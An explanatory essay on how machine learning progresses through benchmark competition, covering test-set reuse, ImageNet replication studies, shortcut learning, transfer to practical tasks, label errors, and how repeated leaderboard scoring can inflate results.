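# Benchmark Competition in Machine Learning as a Self-Improvement Loop

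## How a research field improves by competing on test scores

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing the rules by hand. To make a program that reads handwritten digits, researchers collect thousands of images of digits labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match those answers. For about forty years the field has judged such models mainly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task, with data and a scoring rule, that many groups use to compare their methods. Researchers propose a method, score it, keep it if it beats the earlier ones, and start again from there.

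### Training data, test data and the leaderboard

A model that just stored every example it was given would score perfectly on those examples and might be useless on new ones. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set, which they can use however they like to fit the model, and a separate test set, which they use to score it.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by score. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has all four. The problem is to name the digit in a small grey image. The dataset has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and the metric is the share of test images a method gets wrong. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept an informal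 leaderboard on his website. In a February 1999 snapshot reproduced in *fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), a simple linear classifier has an error rate of 12.0 percent and the best neural network has 0.7 percent.

In symbols, the score of a model *f* on *n* test examples is its average penalty:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the right answer, and ℓ the penalty, which for MNIST is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one. The goal is to estimate the expected error R(f), the average penalty on fresh examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for using the test error as that estimate. The test examples must be independent of the model, they must be independent samples from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. The last condition is easy to check for MNIST. On 10,000 test images,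 a model with a true error of 1 percent will normally have a test error within about 0.2 percentage points of that. Several adjacent entries on the 1999 list differed by less than this (the gap between 0.8 and 0.7 percent is ten images). Leaderboards rarely report error bars, as Church and Hestness (2019) point out in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*.

Competition most threatens the requirement that a model be independent of its test data. If a team changes its model after looking at its test score, the model depends on the test data. The remedy is to keep a validation set, which the team uses during the search to choose between candidate models, and a separate held-out test set, which plays no part in training or choosing. The Netflix Prize, a contest from 2006 to 2009 that offered a million dollars for better predictions of film ratings, worked roughly this way. Netflix kept about three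 million ratings secret, using half for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. The generalization gap is the difference between the score that guided the search and the score on the held-out test. Most academic benchmarks have had no second secret set, so nobody could measure the gap directly.

A new method usually earns attention by beating the best score so far, the "state of the art". Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, call this the "iron rule" of machine learning. It makes the whole field a hill-climber, which makes changes one after another and keeps those that raise a score.

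### From speech recognition to a general practice

Bill Highleyman set out many of the elements of benchmark competition in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and sent his dataset to other researchers by post. But the version that spread came out of a funding crisis in speech recognition, as the linguist Mark Liberman recounts in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the IBM researcher who did much to shape the method.

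In the 1960s John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, brought most American work on machine translation and speech recognition to a halt. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he accused the speech field of living on "glamour" and "deceit". He called the typical project "an experience, not an experiment" because it produced an elaborate system that did little or failed obscurely, and left no sure knowledge behind. From 1972 on, Jelinek's group at IBM addressed this problem by comparing algorithms on stable training and test sets with an automatic score. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, built a new speech programme on the same idea and made whole research groups compete. Liberman calls this approach the common task method.

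One early product was TIMIT, a set of recordings in which 630 speakers read ten sentences each. Many researchers disliked the testing at first and complained that it felt like a return to kindergarten. Kenneth Church, a language researcher whom Barocas and colleagues quote, remembers that people who had objected to a test twice a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour".

Church and Hestness write that during the boom of the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers declared in each funding proposal that the problems in the previous one were solved, and promised something grander. Colleagues told Church that syntax was finished, though no working system could support the claim. Scores that sponsors could check ended that style of argument, at least for a while. Liberman concludes that a very large number of small algorithmic improvements then accumulated over decades, making speech recognition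 and translation workable in many applications without any major breakthrough.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) credits the same practice for the rapid progress of modern AI. He names three ingredients: shared data, shared code, and challenges with a leaderboard. Without a challenge, researchers have no common target, and without shared code, as in the Netflix Prize, they can't build directly on the winner's work. With all three, a researcher can rerun another laboratory's experiment within minutes of hearing about it and start tweaking. Donoho presents this as an alternative to talk of an "AI Singularity". He thinks a community that copies and improves very quickly can look like a mysterious new power from outside. He also suggests that if deep learning had not arrived in 2012, other techniques could have produced many of the same gains under the same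 conditions.

That counterfactual is hard to test, and there is a rival explanation in Donoho's own essay. He writes that the world's computing budget has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the start of the smartphone era, and that billions of dollars have gone into salaries and machines for deep learning. That much money and hardware would probably have sped up even a field with much worse research practices. The narrower claim that easy copying shortens each round looks sound.

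### Why the textbooks predicted failure

Statisticians warned against this way of working early on. A 1973 textbook described a long series of refinements, guided by repeated tests on the same data, as a form of "training on the testing data". A standard 2017 text still tells readers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. But machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, and popular ones are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

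A benchmark score is a proxy that researchers optimise in place of the ability people want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, it will get many short calls, and the manager can no longer use the count to judge how well the staff help callers. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cites the law as part of the standard case against benchmarks, a case he mostly accepts. But in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and he thinks the standard case does not explain why they worked when they should not have.

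Hardt's solution is to separate a model's absolute score from its rank. Accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models mostly does. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, largely agree with rankings on ImageNet, the much larger image benchmark at the centre of the deep learning boom. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images meant to resemble ImageNet only in size, and found that the main ImageNet-era designs ranked in the same order when trained on it from scratch. A faithful re-creation of ImageNet's own test set gave a similar result. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main contribution of benchmarks to science.

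If that is right, it explains much of the puzzle, because hill-climbing only requires knowing which of two models is better. Researchers can badly misjudge how accurate their best model is and still get that comparison right nearly every time.

However, this evidence comes mostly from image classification in a period when competitors trained on the same data. Language models learn from huge scrapes of the web that outsiders cannot inspect, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training data contained more material like the test. Many newer benchmarks also average scores over dozens of tasks, and Hardt notes that adding a few weak models to such a comparison can reorder the leaders. Even in the older period, rankings sometimes misled. Support vector machines, a rival technique, kept pace with neural networks on the digit benchmarks of the 1990s, and Barocas and colleagues cite this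 as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled, but neural networks were clearly better on ImageNet. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, think that shared benchmarks ultimately helped neural networks, because sceptics previously had no way to tell whether the idea was any good.

### One turn of the loop

The Netflix Prize illustrates the whole loop, from proposing a method to copying it. Netflix's data formed a table of 480,189 subscribers by 17,770 films, nearly all of it blank. One proposal for filling the blanks was matrix factorization, which gives every subscriber and every film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by combining the two lists. Contestants trained such models on about 100 million known ratings and submitted predictions for the hidden ones, which Netflix scored. Researchers had suggested the technique for film recommendation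 as early as 1998, but it wasn't clear that it beat the usual approach of looking up similar viewers or films. The leaderboard showed that it did, which led other researchers to select and copy it. A contestant using the name Simon Funk, who often gets the credit for the method, described it online in 2006, and academic researchers built on it for years.

The last step is replacing the benchmark, usually because models have become so good that their scores bunch together at the top. On MNIST, for example, the best methods now reach about 99.87 percent accuracy. Privacy can also be the reason, as when Netflix dropped a second contest it had announced after two researchers identified some of the supposedly anonymous subscribers and lawsuits followed. A new task has to be hard enough to leave room for progress and easy enough that people will try it. One proposal is to update the benchmark continuously,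 with people collecting new examples that defeat the current models, but Hardt's group has proved that progress on such "dynamic benchmarks" can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

The loop is self-improvement in the sense that each round starts with the methods from the previous round, so the field's stock of methods improves. A better film recommender does not propose the next one, and the researchers who built it become more capable only in the ordinary way that people learn from their work.

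People also correct the loop from outside. In the original data behind MNIST, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. This is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between two sets of data, though the term usually refers to the difference between a model's test data and the data it meets later. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources because they wanted the score to reflect learning rather than the shift. They could not have made that choice from scores alone. Nor can people tell from a leaderboard whether its results are useful elsewhere. Judging that takes someone who knows both the contests and the outside tasks. Church and Hestness report that Jack Godfrey, a colleague, saw a large gap between how systems did in academic contests and how they did on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about.

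### Four ways a score can rise without the ability

Adaptive overfitting, the failure that textbooks warn about, happens when earlier results on a test set guide later choices, so that scores rise by fitting those particular test examples. A student could do the same by sitting one multiple-choice paper fifty times, learning only the total mark each time, and keeping whichever changed answers raised it. The mark would rise even though the student knew no more about the subject. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes contestants doing the equivalent, with a public score that keeps improving while the model's true performance does not. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers over a hundred contests on the competition site Kaggle, found surprisingly little adaptive overfitting.

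A different student notices that the longest answer on the exam is usually right. This is shortcut learning, which means solving a test through a pattern that works on its data but is not the intended ability. In a well-known machine learning story, probably invented, a classifier told Russian tanks from American ones by the weather in the photographs. To catch a suspected shortcut, researchers build a challenge set of examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, like an exam where the longest answer is always wrong.

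In selective reporting, researchers try many variants and publish only the one that scored best, or show only the benchmarks where their method wins. This can happen without bad faith. If twenty variants are equally good, one will still score highest by luck, and that may be enough to lead a crowded leaderboard. Donoho concedes that a bundle of random tweaks can win a close contest through noise. Barocas and colleagues add that researchers rarely run the statistical tests that would separate luck from progress, and they cite a 2021 analysis in which many claimed records in language and vision failed such tests.

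The fourth way is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A student who sees the exam paper the night before has the same advantage. Contamination can happen unintentionally when models train on much of the public web, which also contains benchmarks.

Different checks catch different failures. A fresh test set from the same source will reveal adaptive overfitting and models that were picked because they scored well by chance. It will also reveal contamination if the questions are new. It won't reveal a shortcut, because the new examples contain the same misleading pattern. A model can pass all these checks and still perform worse than expected in use if real-world conditions differ from the test data.

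Competing on test scores has drawbacks that the scores don't measure. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, argue that chasing records displaces collaboration between disciplines. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) warns of a "singular focus" on optimising in communities that adopt the common task method. The paper still recommends the method to other sciences, with a secret test set controlled by impartial third parties, because researchers who design and grade their own tests make errors that a shared test would prevent.

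To judge how serious these failures are, we need to know which of them did damage in practice and how much of the measured progress they account for. This matters now because research agents, AI systems that propose, run and evaluate machine-learning experiments by themselves, can take over the researchers' part. The result is an automated research loop, which some people expect to lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving their successors. An agent can try far more variants than a person who tests once an hour, and adaptive overfitting and lucky picks both get worse with the number of tries. It is also less clear who would take Godfrey's role. Would the four failures do more harm if machines ran the loop, or would machines simply get through the same mostly reliable process faster?

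## ImageNet: a test set reused for ten years

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers at Princeton University released in 2009. They searched Flickr and other image sites for each class name, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that matched. The version that became the standard benchmark has 1,000 classes, including well over a hundred kinds of dog. According to *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a scheme for documenting AI tests, this version has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels stay hidden on a server.

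An annual contest on this data ran from 2010 to 2017. Its main score was top-5 error, the share of images for which none of a model's five guesses matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the best error at 28.2 percent in 2010 and 3.57 percent in 2015. Human error is about 5.1 percent, so by 2015 the best model was more accurate than people on this measure. The turning point was 2012, when AlexNet won by about 11 percentage points and revived interest in neural networks. AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, which slides many small learned filters across an image and combines their outputs, layer by layer, into larger patterns.

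In their everyday work, most researchers tuned their models on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public, and then published their scores on those same images instead of on the test set, whose labels are hidden. The "test accuracy" in most ImageNet papers therefore comes from data that had guided the search for better models for years, a practice the textbooks warned against.

### Making the test set again

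In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether reusing the test set had led to overfitting by following the original procedure to build a new one. They did the same for CIFAR-10. That dataset takes little compute to work with, and many more groups had tuned models on it than on ImageNet, so overfitting seemed more likely there.

For ImageNet, the researchers went back to Flickr and kept only pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals, because cars and phones look different now. They showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 candidate images for a class. The instructions, which were close to the original ones, told workers to select the object even if something partly hid it, and to skip drawings and paintings. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained some of the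 original validation images, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies too. They then drew ten new images per class with a matching spread of frequencies. If 40 percent of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. After removing wrong images by hand, they had 10,000 pictures, now known as ImageNet-V2. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team labeled the images themselves and produced a set of 2,000.

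Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table gives some ImageNet results from Recht and colleagues. Accuracy is top-1, meaning the model gets one guess.

| Model | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Drop | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 to 44 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 to 21 |
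| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 to 1 |
| PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, which puts it between the contest winners of 2013 and 2014. By that measure, the drop equals about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed.

### Where the lost points went

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let R̂_old and R̂_new be a model's error on the two test sets, and let R_old and R_new be its expected error on unlimited fresh images from the two sources. Then

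R̂_new − R̂_old = (R_old − R̂_old) + (R_new − R_old) + (R̂_new − R_new)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old test overstates a model's accuracy because researchers tuned on it. The second is the distribution gap, how much harder the new source is than the old one. Recht and colleagues call the third the generalization gap, using the term more narrowly than usual to mean only the random variation from picking 10,000 new images. That variation changes accuracy by at most about 1 point either way at 95 percent confidence, and 2 points at 99.99 percent, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

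For a single model, nobody can separate the other two gaps, because R_old is unknown. Comparing many models helps. The later ones came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning caused the drop, the later models should have lost more. In fact they lost slightly less. Straight lines fit the results well:

- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2
- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

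From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose 26.4 points on the old test, from 56.5 to 82.9 percent, and 28.2 points on the new test, from 44.0 to 72.2 percent. The most recent gains, where overfitting should be worst, also carried over to the new test. PNASNet beats ResNet-152 by 4.6 points on the old images and by 5.2 on the new ones. If researchers had won those 4.6 points by fitting the 50,000 validation images, the lead would have vanished on images that no one had tuned on.

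Recht and colleagues take the slopes above 1 as a sign that better models are also more robust, but their own toy model produces the same pattern without any extra robustness. In the toy model, each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal distribution's S-shaped cumulative curve. If the difficulties have mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy on the whole test is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). A harder test with the same spread of difficulties has a higher μ, which moves every classifier the same distance down the curve. The curve is steepest in the middle, so a classifier near 50 percent loses more points than one near 80. A shift of 0.35 would take AlexNet from 56.5 to 42.6 percent and PNASNet from 82.9 to 72.6, close to the measured 44.0 and 72.2. A somewhat harder test would therefore explain most of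 the pattern, and the evidence against overfitting is just that the gains did not shrink.

This test could still miss overfitting if tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the line would look the same. Ruling that out would require a second test set drawn at random from the original pool and withheld from the start, and Recht and colleagues knew of none.

Neither retuning the models nor training them on part of the new data explained the drop, but the rule for choosing images had a large effect. When the researchers took the ten most frequently selected candidates in each class, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. When they drew at random from images that at least 70 percent of workers had selected, models scored 3 points lower. With the matched frequencies, models scored 12 points lower. All three sets came from the same Flickr pool and passed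 the same check by hand. The 14-point spread between them is about as wide as the spread among all the convolutional networks after AlexNet.

### A bias in the copy

If selection frequency matters that much, a small mistake in matching it could produce much of the drop. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found such a mistake. About ten workers judged each image for the new test set, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The Flickr candidates were mostly poor examples of their class, while the ImageNet images had already been filtered once. Among images with a measured frequency of 0.8, those from Flickr were therefore more likely to have been overrated by chance, and those from ImageNet underrated. Matching the two sets on measured frequency made the new test set harder than the old one.

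Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair ones that land heads each time, their results match those of the trick coins, but another ten flips would reveal the difference.

The team measured the frequencies again by showing both sets of images to 40 new workers per image. The average was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, although the new ones had been 2 points ahead in the first round. The team then estimated how models would score if the new images had the same true frequencies as the old. Reweighting by the new measurements cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers still contain some noise, and a standard statistical correction for it reduced the drop to 4.6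 points. A fuller model of the noise left 3.6 points unexplained, give or take 1.5.

This makes the networks look less brittle than they did in 2019, but it also removes some of the evidence against overfitting. The slope falls from 1.13 in their data to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so a point gained on the old test corresponds to about a point on the new one, possibly slightly less. Only a slope far below 1 would show that the progress was an illusion. Even if tuning caused all of the remaining 3.6 points, that would be small beside the 26 points gained since AlexNet. Tuning may well have caused less, since Engstrom and colleagues list further biases that they could not measure. For example, two generations of workers, who may have used slightly different criteria, approved the original images, while only one approved the new ones.

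### What the networks had learned

A new test set built the same way as the old one can't reveal shortcuts. People recognise a cat mainly by its shape, and many researchers assumed that convolutional networks did too. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They showed the pictures to human volunteers and to four networks trained on ImageNet.

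When people gave one of the two answers, they chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9 percent of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. AlexNet has the lowest ImageNet score of the four and comes closest to the human pattern. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but six years of rising accuracy had not made the networks see more like people.

This was possible because small details are often enough to classify an ImageNet image correctly. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that reaches a top-5 accuracy of 70.0 percent on ImageNet using only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain the outline of almost any object. Relying on such details is a form of shortcut learning.

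"Texture" may be the wrong word, though. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects that forcing a network to choose between two conflicting cues doesn't measure how much it needs either one. When shape, texture and colour were suppressed separately, convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. Newer designs and training methods reduced that dependence substantially. The underlying worry mostly remains, since a network that relies on fragments of outline is still not using the whole object.

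In 2019 Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a test set of unusual photographs that vary the viewpoint, rotation and background of objects. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) reports that standard ImageNet models lose 40 to 45 points on it. For someone who wants a robot to find a hammer lying on a bed, this drop matters far more than the few points that might be lost to adaptive overfitting.

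### Whether the gains carried over

Most people who use a network trained on ImageNet want it for their own images rather than ImageNet's, so they usually continue training it on those images, which is called transfer learning. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested transfer learning with 16 networks on 12 other image datasets. ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy after transfer, at 0.96 when they retrained the whole network and 0.99 when they kept its learned features fixed.

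They also found a small case of Goodhart's law. Several common training tricks raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the fixed features much worse for other tasks, so a researcher who looked only at the leaderboard would have kept them.

Five years later Kornblith returned to the question in Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* The three authors noticed that all 12 of the earlier datasets had come from the web, often through keyword searches on the same sites that supplied ImageNet. They chose six datasets that specialists had collected for a practical purpose and tuned 19 network designs, from AlexNet to models of 2022, on each. Among designs above 70 percent on ImageNet, they measured how much one more point there was worth on the practical task, with every task scored from 0 to 100:

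| Task | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 0.11 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Satellite images | 0.00 |

The line for eye disease was flat even though the task still had room for improvement. Fang and colleagues could check this because the data came from a public contest, where the winning entry scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. With larger images, extra data and more varied training pictures, the team's ResNet-50 scored 0.896. Varying the colours and angles of the training pictures added about 0.03 by itself. A better ImageNet design didn't help. ResNet-152, a deeper network that does better on ImageNet, scored 0.890 with the same changes.

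The pattern also holds for more recent models. *BioBench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for biological images, compares 46 of them on three ecology tasks. It reports that once models pass 75 percent on ImageNet, their ImageNet score no longer predicts how well they do on those tasks.

The best evidence on the other side is that models rank in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. To make ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt chose 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet classes and collected 1,000 web images for each by matching captions to dictionary definitions. No person checked the labels, and many are wrong. They then trained nine well-known designs on it from scratch and gave each the same tuning budget, because someone who knew the expected order could otherwise keep tuning until it appeared. The best design reached about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent on ImageNet. But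 the order stayed the same, and the designs' improvements over AlexNet on ImageNot were nearly proportional to those on ImageNet, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a quite different dataset could have led the field to the same designs. That seems right for the large steps. However, they picked designs that were already popular, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would probably never have become popular. ImageNot's pictures also come from the web, as did those in the datasets on which Kornblith, Shlens and Le found strong transfer.

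The two sets of results can both be true. Fang and colleagues also see strong trends on their practical tasks across the whole range from AlexNet upward, but weaker ones once they leave out the designs that score below 70 percent. The early gains came from learning how to train large convolutional networks at all, and they helped almost everywhere. Many of the later gains seem to help mainly on web photographs.

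### Changing the data instead of the network

Changing the training data improved robustness more than designing better networks did. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from a huge number of web images paired with their accompanying text. It classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best, so it needs no ImageNet training. OpenAI reported that CLIP did far better on sketches, artistic renderings and odd viewpoints than ImageNet-trained networks with the same ImageNet accuracy.

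Leaderboard tuning was unlikely to produce networks that recognize drawings. The workers who filtered ImageNet's training and test images were told to skip drawings and paintings. A change that helped a network with drawings would have added almost nothing to its leaderboard score, so researchers had no reason to keep it. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt trace the problem to how ImageNet's makers chose the pictures. People who select images by looking at them keep the stereotypical ones. Selecting by caption alone lets in much more variety, and networks trained on ImageNet do significantly worse on a version of ImageNet rebuilt that way.

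Geirhos and colleagues gave the clearest evidence that data can change what a network relies on, because they kept the network's design fixed. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removes the original texture but keeps the overall shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of only 16.4 percent on the repainted images. The same design trained on them reached 79.0 percent, and it chose shape over texture 81 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the ordinary network. Training on both kinds of image, then finishing on ordinary ones, raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1 to 76.7 percent, a minor gain by the leaderboard's measure, but it raised the score on a separate task, locating objects in a scene, from 70.7 to 75.1.

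Some of the difference between older and newer kinds of model persists. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) identifies 410 ImageNet pictures that show a toy, a drawing or another stylised version of an object. EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet labels, scores 9.8 points lower on these than on single-object pictures in general. Three CLIP-type models lose about 4 points, and three general-purpose chat models that accept images lose 1 to 2. With so few pictures, a difference of a point or two means little, but the gap between EfficientNetV2 and the chat models is probably real.

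Volkov and colleagues credit learning from language. The comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of variety, since the models that learn from text have also seen far more kinds of picture. The scores may also reflect familiarity. A model trained on much of the web has already seen plenty of sketches, so a test made of sketches no longer measures how it copes with something new. That hardly matters to most users, who want the sketch recognised, but it makes the score a weaker guide to how the model will handle the next unfamiliar kind of image.

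### Where vision models now stand

In 2026 the leading models score so close to the top of ImageNet that wrong labels make it hard to measure them. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, who relabeled all 50,000 validation images with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8 percent contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One image labeled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same, which the annotators confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

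On the corrected labels, EVA-02, one of the strongest models trained on ImageNet, is 91.4 percent accurate, practically the same as before. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rises from 72.5 to 77.6 percent. Some of that rise comes from more generous scoring, because a model may now name any object in the picture. The rest raises the question of why correcting thousands of wrong labels barely changes the accuracy of a specialized model like EVA-02.

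The likely reason is that it had learned to reproduce many of them. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, an earlier study by the same group (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), covers 625 of the classes. In those classes, 9.5 percent of the images show something from the list but have the wrong label. EVA-02 agreed with the old label and with none of the corrected ones on 5.8 percent of all images, so it repeated the mistake on about six in ten of the mislabeled ones. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, did so on about four in ten. Some agreement is natural, since people and models both confuse look-alike snakes. But EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's own training labels, which probably contain many of the same confusions.

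Recht and colleagues could not have caught this by repeating the original procedure, because a second set of similar pictures with similar labels would contain similar mistakes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found signs of it by comparing models' scores on the original labels with their scores on an earlier set of corrected labels. The two scores rose together among the weaker half of the models but were less closely linked among the stronger half. Several models already agreed with the new human judgements more often than the original labels did. From about that point, a further gain on ImageNet was poor evidence of better vision.

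A general-purpose model's score also depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. When Kisel and colleagues gave one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, all 1,000 class names and accepted only an exact match, it scored 43.4 percent on the original labels. When they let it describe the picture freely and matched the description to the nearest class name, it scored 62.0 percent. That gap of nearly 19 points is wider than the one between EVA-02 and GPT-4o, so an ImageNet ranking that mixes the two kinds of model is of little use unless everyone asks in the same way.

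The usual response to a worn-out test is to keep the examples that models still get wrong and call them hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows that this can fill the new test with mislabeled images. Guo ran 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers on the validation images and found 1,892 that all of them missed. Of those that could be checked against the corrected labels, 61 percent had a wrong label, and only 11 percent were what a benchmark builder would want, correctly labeled pictures of a single object. Among the new images from 2019, 67 percent of those that all 66 classifiers missed are also mislabeled. Careful checking by people can prevent this. ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs that annotators reviewed after models had failed on them, has no more label errors than ImageNet itself. But in ImageNet-Hard, a successor built from seven datasets, 32 percent of the pictures taken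 from ImageNet have no correct label, so a model can score on them only by giving a wrong answer.

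## Kaggle, metric learning and Chatbot Arena: what repeated scoring does to a ranking

Ten years of reuse did little harm to ImageNet's test set, but ImageNet is only one benchmark, and its test set is unusually large. In theory, repeated scoring can do much more damage, and results elsewhere in machine learning are mixed. On the contest site Kaggle, tens of thousands of submissions barely distorted the scores. In metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two images are, most of the published progress disappeared when researchers reran the comparisons fairly.

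### How far off a score can be

Suppose a team settles on one model before it sees any test results. The model's score on n test examples is then an average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that such an average misses its expected value by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). If the team settles on k models in advance and tests them all, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most k times larger. Setting this chance equal to d, the risk of failure the team will accept, and solving for ε gives

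ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With 10,000 test examples and a 5 percent risk of failure, the error is at most 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million. The number of models enters the formula through a logarithm, so testing a thousand times as many adds less than a point to the maximum error. The number of examples matters far more. With only 100 examples, a single model's score could be off by nearly 14 points.

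ARC, a collection of visual reasoning puzzles, had a private test set of only 100 tasks, and by 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on it, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). For 10,000 models fixed in advance, the formula allows an error of up to 25 points on 100 tasks.

### Beating a leaderboard with coin flips

The formula only holds if nobody chooses a model after looking at earlier scores, but people who hill-climb do exactly that. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how badly the formula can fail when they do. A slightly stronger version goes like this.

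In a hypothetical contest to predict 10,000 coin flips, a contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and sees the score of each. By chance, some lists score 50.4 percent and others 49.6. The contestant reverses every guess in the lists that scored below half, so that a 49.6 becomes a 50.4. All 1,000 lists are now slightly better than chance on this test. The contestant then submits the majority vote of the lists for each flip.

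The vote scores about 60 percent. On average, about 504 of the 1,000 lists are now right on each flip and 496 are wrong, a lead of 8 votes. The random spread in that lead is about 32 votes (the square root of 1,000), and an average lead of a quarter of the spread wins the vote about 60 percent of the time. In general, a vote of k lists beats chance by roughly √(k/n)/π, as long as k is well below n. On new coin flips the same procedure is right half the time, because the contestant has learned nothing that predicts them.

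Those 10 points are more than four times the 2.3 that the formula allows for a thousand models fixed in advance. But the contestant used the scores to choose the final list from 2^1000 possible lists, one for every combination of reversals. If k is 2^1000, the formula allows an error of 19 points, so the 10 points are within the limit.

Blum and Hardt discarded the worse half of the lists instead of reversing them. They simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. When scores were rounded to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, the final vote got a strongly inflated public score but did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

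### Reporting only real improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that releases less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score, so the contestant learns only that the submission did not beat that score by more than the margin.

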